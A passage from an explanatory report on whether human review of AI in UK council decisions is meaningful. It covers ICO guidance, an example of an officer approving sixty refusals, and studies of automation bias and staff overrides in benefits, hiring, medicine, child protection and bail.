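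The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write the code, according to the Mondaq version of Arnold & Porter's article. The firm expects that courts, and the regulator when it enforces the law, will have to take the finished code into account, which would give it more weight than ordinary guidance. It doesn't expect the code to take effect until 2027. The regulator was still gathering material in November, when A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reported that responses about agents would help develop the code.

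The Information Commission replaced the ICO as the UK's data protection regulator on 30 September 2026, during this work, though law firms still call it the ICO. Its members share responsibility for decisions that a single commissioner used to make, but its role and powers are the same, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

The ICO's final guidance probably won't specify exactly which degrees of human involvement count as meaningful. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), describes an option that would have done so, along with a wide review of technical measures. The ICO rated this option red for deliverability, partly because smaller organisations might find the technical recommendations difficult, and chose to clarify the general concepts instead.

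### What the regulator found

The ICO's most detailed evidence of token review comes from employers. For *Recruitment rewired*, ICO staff spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about software that scores and ranks job applicants, and concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions.

Employers used these tools mostly at the start of recruitment, when they had the most applicants to sort. One company in the ICO's *Key findings* received around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then chose by hand who went through. They argued that this was meaningful involvement.

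The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* chapter reports that managers prioritised the highest-scoring candidates but were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those lower down. They rubber-stamped those lower scores or, in some cases, didn't intervene at all. So the software could decide who was rejected even when a person was involved throughout the process. The employers hadn't provided the legal safeguards because they didn't think they were making automated decisions, though many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

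These employers volunteered, and the ICO neither audited them nor studied what happened to candidates, so its findings don't show how common the problem is. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may well be more confident in their processes than those who don't. Councils also face a different pressure. The company had only 100 places, so it had to turn away nearly everyone, whereas a council can grant a reduction to each applicant who qualifies. But officers with a long queue still have a reason to hurry through cases the software has marked for refusal.

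The ICO reviewed councils' benefits and housing systems in 2023. If having a person in the process was enough to satisfy it then, the same councils might not do as well under the criteria in the 2026 draft.

Organisations' own accounts are much more positive. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. But the survey covered all uses of AI, including many that involve no decision about anyone. Respondents were also judging their own checks, and the hiring managers' employers would probably have said that they checked the outputs too.

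The impact assessment also reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. Many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and the ICO attributes the low figure to the human involvement in these systems. The ICO's recruitment work gives a reason to doubt this explanation, since it found that some tools employers described as decision support could be making the decisions.

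### Sixty refusals in an hour

Suppose a council's software assesses applications for a council tax reduction and recommends refusing sixty of them. An officer opens the list. Each row shows the applicant's name, the income the software calculated, a one-sentence reason and an "approve" button. The payslips are in a different system. The officer approves all sixty refusals within an hour, and the letters go out overnight.

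| Part of the test | What happened | Does it pass? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The officer could grant a reduction without asking a manager | Probably | Nothing, if managers really do accept changes |
| Competence | The officer knows council tax well but has had no training on the software | Doubtful | Training on how the software calculates income and where it goes wrong |
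| Evidence | The officer saw the software's figure and reason, but no payslips | No | The officer reads the application and payslips alongside the recommendation |
| Time | One minute for each case | Not for most cases | A workload that lets the officer spend longer on complicated cases |
| Consideration | The officer approved every row and recorded nothing else | Almost certainly not | The officer reaches a conclusion on each case and records the reason |
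| Before it takes effect | The officer finished before the letters went out | Yes | Nothing |

The sixty refusals are probably solely automated decisions, even though the officer spent an hour on them. An EU council would therefore need an exception to justify them, and a UK council should have provided the safeguards. If the software used an applicant's sensitive data, a UK council may not have been allowed to refuse that applicant without a proper review.

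The speed doesn't prove this by itself. If twenty of the applicants had declared an income more than twice the limit, a trained officer with the application form on the screen could check each of these in a minute, and those twenty reviews might count. The other forty might include people with irregular hours or two part-time jobs, whose income the officer would need to work out again. Because the test applies to each decision, the same hour could contain both real and token reviews.

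The officer could instead spend the whole hour on six applications and approve the other fifty-four unread. That would be a better way to find out whether the software is reliable, but in law only the six would have had a review.

Reviewing all sixty applications properly, at ten minutes each, would take ten hours instead of one, and the council might decide that it can't afford this. A UK council could then stop presenting the decisions as the officer's, tell applicants that the decisions are automated, and use the officer's time for people who ask for a review. This would go against the government's voluntary AI Playbook, and the council would still have to meet the conditions on sensitive data. If nine applicants asked for a review, and each review took twenty minutes, the officer would need three hours. The other fifty-one would get no review, including anyone who assumed the council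 was right when the software had misread their payslip.

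## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

An officer can meet every part of the legal test and still miss the AI's mistake. For example, an officer may genuinely review a refusal by reading the payslips before approving it, but not notice that the software misread them.

Experiments give mixed results on whether people notice when the AI is wrong. Professionals sometimes follow wrong advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. In other experiments, most people ignore the machine when other evidence contradicts it, and many reject correct advice. The results seem to depend largely on how hard the question is and whether the reviewer can see the contrary evidence.

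### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error happens when someone acts on incorrect output from the system. For example, an officer might refuse a council tax reduction because the software overstated the applicant's income, even though the correct payslips are on the desk. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a supervisor might read only the conversations that the assistant marks as urgent, and miss an unflagged message from a resident whose partner has changed the locks.

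These terms come from cockpit research in the 1990s, when the aviation industry was adding computers to aircraft to reduce human error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the flight. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had the computer, which announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the computer sometimes wasn't.

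The flights contained 100 events. The computer handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

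Students who had the computer still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Similarly, a council's overall error rate might fall after it introduces AI, even as a few residents with simple cases get wrong answers that an officer working alone would not have given.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, even though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. A council that asks its officers whether they check the AI's work could also get sincere but misleading answers.

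### Why people miss errors

Trust can't be the only reason people follow a computer's wrong instructions. Students in Skitka's study thought the computer's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones.

Aviation Today lists other causes that Skitka and colleagues proposed. People take mental shortcuts, and they try less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. They also tend to obey authority, which a computer can seem to have. The magazine adds that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt their own understanding before they doubt the machine. An officer who first opens a case after the software has summarised it is in a similar position.

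Workload also matters, since the students had to keep the joystick on target while they checked the gauges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked through an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Many council systems make it easier to agree with the AI than to disagree. Approving a refusal may take one click, while changing it means opening the payslips in another system, recalculating the income and writing down a reason.

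Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare, as they were for the officer with 200 draft letters to approve. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), on the safety of medical advice from AI, points out that a very accurate model can make people more likely to accept its errors without noticing them. A more accurate system might therefore make fewer errors, but people might catch a smaller share of them.

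*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI.

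Skitka also asked whether people fail to look at the other evidence or look at it and discount it. A council needs to know which is happening in its own offices. Putting the payslips on the same screen as the recommendation would help an officer who hasn't been looking at them, but it would do much less for one who assumes the software has read them more accurately.

### Caseworkers and a benefits chatbot

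The experiment closest to council work is *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people with low incomes apply for food benefits under a US federal programme called SNAP, but they don't decide the applications. They advise people on a dozen or more programmes, so they can't easily become experts in any one, and a chatbot that knows the rules could be useful.

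Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions between May and July 2025. The researchers wrote the questions using government data on mistakes in real SNAP cases, and two experts who audit such cases confirmed each answer. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment when reporting their income. A client over 60 could, but a younger client without a disability couldn't.

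Thirty-one caseworkers answered without help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The suggestions came from language models, but the researchers chose them in advance to control how many were wrong. The chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53%, with 21 of 45 suggestions wrong, to 100%.

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Even a chatbot that was only 53% to 73% accurate raised the average score by 8 percentage points. The rise was 24 points with a chatbot that was 80% to 93% accurate and 27 points with one that was 96% to 100% accurate.

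#### What a wrong suggestion did

The average hides large losses on individual questions. Gosciak and colleagues analysed 35 questions separately, comparing caseworkers who saw a plausible wrong suggestion with those who saw the correct suggestion or none. They sorted the questions by how well caseworkers did without help.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
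| Easy | 75% correct | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on the easy questions. Three in four caseworkers answered these correctly on their own, but fewer than one in three did after seeing a wrong suggestion. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. On the hard questions, caseworkers had little to lose from bad advice and a lot to gain from good advice.

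As a council might expect, the AI helped caseworkers with unfamiliar questions. But caseworkers didn't reliably catch its mistakes on familiar questions, even though a council might count on them to do so.

These results also give a rough estimate of how many errors caseworkers would catch. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers were right 73% of the time after a correct suggestion and about 18% of the time after a wrong one. If a chatbot got 85 of 100 similar questions right, caseworkers who saw its answers would get about 62 of those 85 right and about 3 of the other 15. Their total of 65 is far more than the 38 they would get right alone, but 20 fewer than the chatbot. They would correct about 3 of its errors and replace about 23 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The 35 questions were harder than the full set, so the balance between errors corrected and errors introduced would probably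 be better in ordinary work.

#### Ignoring correct answers

Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers were less accurate than the chatbot once its accuracy reached about 80%, and much less accurate when it exceeded 90%. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers still got about one question in four wrong, although the right answer was nearly always on the screen. On hard questions, they answered 65% correctly with a chatbot that made no mistakes. The researchers call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau", where underreliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right.

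Many caseworkers accepted wrong answers and many rejected right ones, possibly because they couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and how accurate they thought it was was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it.

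If this is right, telling staff to be more sceptical won't help a council much, because they would reject more of the right answers as well as more of the wrong ones. Telling them to trust the system more would have the opposite effect. To reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, staff need a way to tell which are wrong, such as checking them against the rule or the applicant's documents.

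Gosciak and colleagues assume that chatbots will keep improving, so they regard caseworkers' failure to use correct answers as a much larger problem than the harm from wrong ones. That may be true on average, but the two problems affect different residents. A resident whose caseworker ignores good advice is often no worse off than before the chatbot arrived, while one whose caseworker follows bad advice on an easy question may lose a benefit they would otherwise have received.

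#### How far the results apply

The sample was small, with only seven caseworkers at some levels of accuracy. Multiple-choice questions are also simpler than real enquiries. The researchers tested an existing chatbot for caseworkers, built by a company called Nava, and it scored 85% on multiple-choice versions of 89 questions and 76% when it had to answer them in its own words.

The suggestions were also not typical, because experts had picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. Caseworkers didn't have to work out what to ask. About 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, but their results pointed in the same direction as everyone else's.

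The most important limit is probably that the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google, other chatbots or similar tools, whereas a council officer can normally look up the rule. The experiment tested whether people notice mistakes from memory, and only 4% of these caseworkers were very familiar with the material. An experienced benefits officer with the council's scheme and the applicant's payslips open would probably catch more. The results may be a better guide to contact centre staff, who answer questions about every service the council runs while a caller waits. Caseworkers worked at almost the same speed with and without the suggestions, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without.

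### Dutch civil servants and a teacher's score

Three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), found much less deference. Participants acted as members of a school board choosing which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from the personnel department and a score out of ten predicting future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

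The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so each participant had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
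| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Members of the public rarely followed either the algorithm or the consultants, and did so about equally often. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported no evidence of automation bias.

Their test was stricter than Skitka's because it looked for people who defer to a machine more than they would to a person giving the same advice. An officer who follows any confident recommendation, from software or a colleague, wouldn't show automation bias under this definition but would still send out the wrong letter. Even under the looser definition, though, about nine in ten of their participants went against the score.

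The childcare benefits scandal probably influenced the civil servants. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when choosing benefit claims to check, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The government resigned in January 2021, a few weeks before the third experiment. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

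The scandal also shows why the experimental result isn't conclusive. Tax officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information, but their review made the harm worse. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname in half of the cases and a Dutch surname in the other half. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants dismissed her based on the score when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The difference was only borderline statistically significant, and it was about the same whether the score came from an algorithm or from people. The researchers call this pattern "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

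The civil servants did the reverse, and were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname (5.0%, compared with 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may instead have given the answer they thought they should, since a panel with links to the government had invited them. Either way, a council shouldn't count on the effect lasting. The researchers couldn't say how long it would, and they expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that usually work.

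### Recruiters and a biased AI

People can ignore most of an AI's advice and still pass on its errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, showed this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the summer of 2023, they had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each make 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

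The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played an investment game. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well. A third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest had help from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" system left both out. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

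This warning made no difference to how much people relied on the AI. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory generic system as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely, choosing the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time even when the grades clearly differed, but this was enough to change who they chose. Professionals working alone had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a bias against women with the generic one. Italians also did worse under the generic system, and the fair one didn't remove bias over nationality.

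Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. It is still a problem for anyone relying on a human check, because these professionals weren't rejecting the discriminatory advice in particular. They were overriding both systems, partly to suit their own preferences, so a low rate of agreement doesn't necessarily show independent judgement.

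The experiment may understate how well council staff would oversee an AI, because the professionals were paid for picking good performers and nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An officer with a clear duty to treat applicants equally might behave differently, but would find it as hard as Amsterdam's caseworkers did to see the bias from one case at a time.

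The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Doctors and wrong advice from a chatbot

Researchers have tested the newest language models mostly on doctors, who train for longer than benefits officers but do quite different work. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations.

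Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who may never have seen the errors.

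These doctors were free to ignore the chatbot and had recently learned about its weaknesses, yet many still made mistakes. Training may have reduced the effect, but the trial can't show this because every doctor was trained. A later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that on-screen accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

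#### When the AI cites a source

Many chatbots now show where an answer came from, and Gosciak and colleagues suggest that word-for-word quotations from policy could help caseworkers check it. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that sources can also mislead. In the study, 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own.

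Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Of these, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

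The numbers are small, and the doctors judged for themselves whether the sources agreed with the AI. A doctor who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to think the source agreed with it, so the source may not have caused the change of mind. Still, a source could mislead council staff. An assistant could link to the correct page of the council tax reduction scheme but misapply it to income from a lodger. An officer who opens the link and finds a real rule about lodgers may feel they have checked the answer.

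Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also have protected the doctors, whereas an officer with a draft refusal usually sees the AI's conclusion first.

#### In a real clinic

A randomised trial in working clinics was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, a statistical model should have told the two sets of notes apart, but the model did little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in areas such as diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans.

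This is good evidence that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't show how often they noticed its mistakes, because the researchers compared the notes, not the errors.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they put people in very different situations.

| Study | Who decided | Where the contrary evidence was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
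| Skitka | Students in a flight simulator | On gauges and a map, during a demanding joystick task | They followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | In their own memory | On easy questions, wrong advice cut accuracy from 75% to 30% |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Dutch civil servants | In the same table as the score | 4.8% followed the algorithm's score |
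| Gaudeul and colleagues | Recruiters and bankers | In a general warning, with the pattern visible only across many choices | They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one |
| Chanda and colleagues | Doctors | In their own first answer and the AI's sources | They kept 8 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one |

The clearest difference between the Dutch participants and the caseworkers is the evidence they had against the score. The Dutch participants had a short written evaluation next to the score that obviously conflicted with it, while the caseworkers had only what they could remember. The officer who approved sixty refusals from a list, without seeing the payslips, was closer to the caseworkers' position.

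People have more to gain from AI on hard questions, but they are also less able to tell when it's wrong. The caseworkers' results on easy questions show that people can miss the AI's errors even when they know the answer.

Some researchers think weak motivation explains much of the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine had used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Doing their real job may not protect council officers from the bias, though, because the radiologists in the mammogram study were experts doing a familiar task and still showed some of the strongest bias.

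A large experiment on military decisions points towards underreliance instead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, as did most other recent experiments. It's easier to show people a wrong answer than to test whether they notice a missing one. Councils therefore have less recent evidence on omission errors, even though a missed emergency is one of the most serious mistakes their assistants could make.

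Recent experience also affects what people do. The Dutch civil servants had just watched an algorithm help bring down their government. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Officers at a council that has used a reliable system for a year have had an experience much more like the radiologists'.

### What happens after months of checking

None of these experiments followed people through months of routine review in a working office. Skitka's students flew for about an hour, the caseworkers probably took about half an hour, and the Dutch civil servants made a single decision. Even the trial in real clinics measured whether doctors' notes changed, not whether their attention lasted.

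The errors were also far more frequent than they would be in a good council system. Doctors in the Pakistani trial could see three wrong recommendations in 75 minutes. An officer who reviews twenty draft refusals a day, from software that gets one in fifty wrong, would see about two errors a week. They could go several days without finding anything to correct, and might never learn of the errors they missed. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed recruiters and bankers, who said that without feedback they could not judge their own performance or the AI's.

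Officers might get better at noticing errors with time. Someone who uses the same software every day could learn that it often mistakes weekly payslips for monthly ones, which no participant in a half-hour experiment could do. Officers might also get worse, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect if the system performs well and people become used to trusting it. Offices also have queues, targets and managers, which these experiments did not test. Field studies of child-protection staff come closer to these conditions because they follow decisions about real families.

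## Do outcomes improve when staff overrule the AI?

Newham Council promises that a person can override AI in decisions that affect residents' rights. That promise doesn't establish whether outcomes improve when staff use this power. An officer with full authority to grant council tax reductions could still grant them mostly to the wrong applicants.

The evidence is mixed. US child-protection staff who could disregard a risk score seem to have used that freedom fairly well, but most bail judges in one US city did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Much seems to depend on whether staff have relevant information that the system lacks.

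### Why counting overrides isn't enough

A 10% override rate could mean that officers correct every mistake the AI makes, or that they miss all its mistakes and spoil one good decision in ten. To tell which, the council has to know what would have happened without the overrides, and usually nobody sees that.

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have turned up to court. When a child-protection team sends an investigator and the child stays safe, the visit may have protected the child, or the child may never have been in danger.

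Councils can check whether an override was right more easily for some decisions than for others. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish tasks with an answer that people could in principle find out from predictions about what someone will do, which even the best forecaster sometimes gets wrong. If staff overrule the AI on an applicant's income, a second officer can look up the figure. Whether a family will lose its home within three months is a prediction, and if the council steps in, it may never learn whether the family needed help.

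The main field studies concern predictions, so they may understate how well officers could do on facts they can check.

### A hotline with faulty scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. A statistical model used the county's records on the family to estimate how likely the children were to enter care or be reported again. Staff decided whether to send an investigator. If the score for entering care was 18 or higher, the system flagged the call, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

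A fault made the live system read some records as zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the wrong scores with those the model should have given and found that most of the errors were small.

Staff did well when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Among the families they investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

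Staff did less well with false flags, investigating 57% of the calls the system had flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged calls. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) analysed the same fault more fully in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and concluded that staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases, with a slight tendency to defer to it when they needed a supervisor's approval. That tendency rests on 41 calls and wasn't statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that needing permission discourages staff from overruling the tool.

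The fault didn't affect calls at random, which makes the good results harder to interpret. Calls with scores that were too low may have been more serious in ways staff could hear on the phone. Staff didn't just follow the score, but they may have been responding to the call without noticing that the score was wrong.

Staff could also open the original records, which had the correct figures, and many had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who joined later would do as well. After several years of using AI, a council would have more officers who have never assessed an application without it.

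Staff judgement also kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the score alone would have made it. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, the same nine-point gap as before. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated the highest-scoring calls instead, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a 15-point gap. They don't show which gap better matched the children's needs.

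### What caseworkers say when they disagree

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) had a rare chance to see what people say when they overrule a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, they transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Some teams could see a score for the child's risk of being placed in care outside the home within two years. These teams were supposed to form a view first, then look at the score and take it into account.

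Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One described a 12 as "a very neutral number". The researchers never saw them question a score that matched their view. When a score conflicted with their view, they looked for reasons it was wrong and usually kept their decision. The score changed only two decisions, after a 16 and a 20, and both times the team became more cautious.

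Some of the caseworkers' reasons were good. The score used past records and left out the new report, so it couldn't reflect a recent divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. They also knew which child was living with which parent, and whether the person making the report was in a custody dispute.

Other reasons were guesses about how the software worked. Caseworkers often assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, but this tool didn't use them. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials. A council officer could similarly reject a correct recommendation because they wrongly believe the software ignores overtime pay.

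Eiermann and colleagues recorded decisions but not what happened to the children, so they can't say how often the caseworkers were right. In the meetings, caseworkers looked for mistakes in the score only when they disagreed with it, so they would probably miss any mistake that they and the software both made.

### Fewer injured children

The strongest evidence that staff can use a score well comes from a randomised trial in another Colorado county. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random half of households, the team deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score based on the family's past records. Teams could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

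Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records, which the child-protection agency doesn't control. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also slightly lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

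The teams achieved this by choosing better among all the children, without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. The children they didn't investigate later had less harm recorded in hospital, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. Notes from the meetings mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear.

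Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. If so, the score helped staff even though they often didn't follow it.

The trial compared staff who had the score with staff who didn't, so it can't directly show that staff improved on the algorithm. Letting the algorithm decide alone would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated that staff with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and better than staff would have done under a rule forcing them to investigate every child above a certain score. These estimates depend on assumptions that the randomised comparison doesn't need.

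#### A less encouraging county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, are more doubtful about letting staff use a score as they like. They studied a large county in the western US where, because of a technical limit, only teams meeting in the morning could see the score. Their data included about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, though their main estimates used fewer.

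The researchers report that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals and had little effect on high-risk ones. The effects were small, varied with the statistical model and faded over time. Because timestamps were unreliable, the researchers also couldn't tell morning meetings from afternoon ones before the tool was introduced, so the two may already have differed.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that a policy based on the score would have been better than staff decisions at predicting which children entered care within two years. They suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk referral unless the team gives reasons not to. This would make overriding the score more work, but staff would still have the final say.

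The comparison favours the score because its developers trained it to predict entry into care, while staff had to decide whether the new report described abuse or neglect as the law defines it. The score didn't take the new report into account. A child's entry into care is also partly the agency's own choice, so predicting it isn't the same as predicting harm. Vaithianathan has an interest in the question too, having led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial.

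### Bail judges

In the US, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, based on factors such as age and past arrests. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have jailed.

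By law, judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so there was a clear standard for judging their decisions. But nobody could see what the jailed defendants would have done if released. To get round this, Angelova and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The researchers asked whether fewer of those released would have missed court or been arrested again if the judge had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. The researchers estimated this from the results of other judges who saw a similar mix of defendants and released nearly all the low-scoring ones. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge didn't look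 worse just for being lenient.

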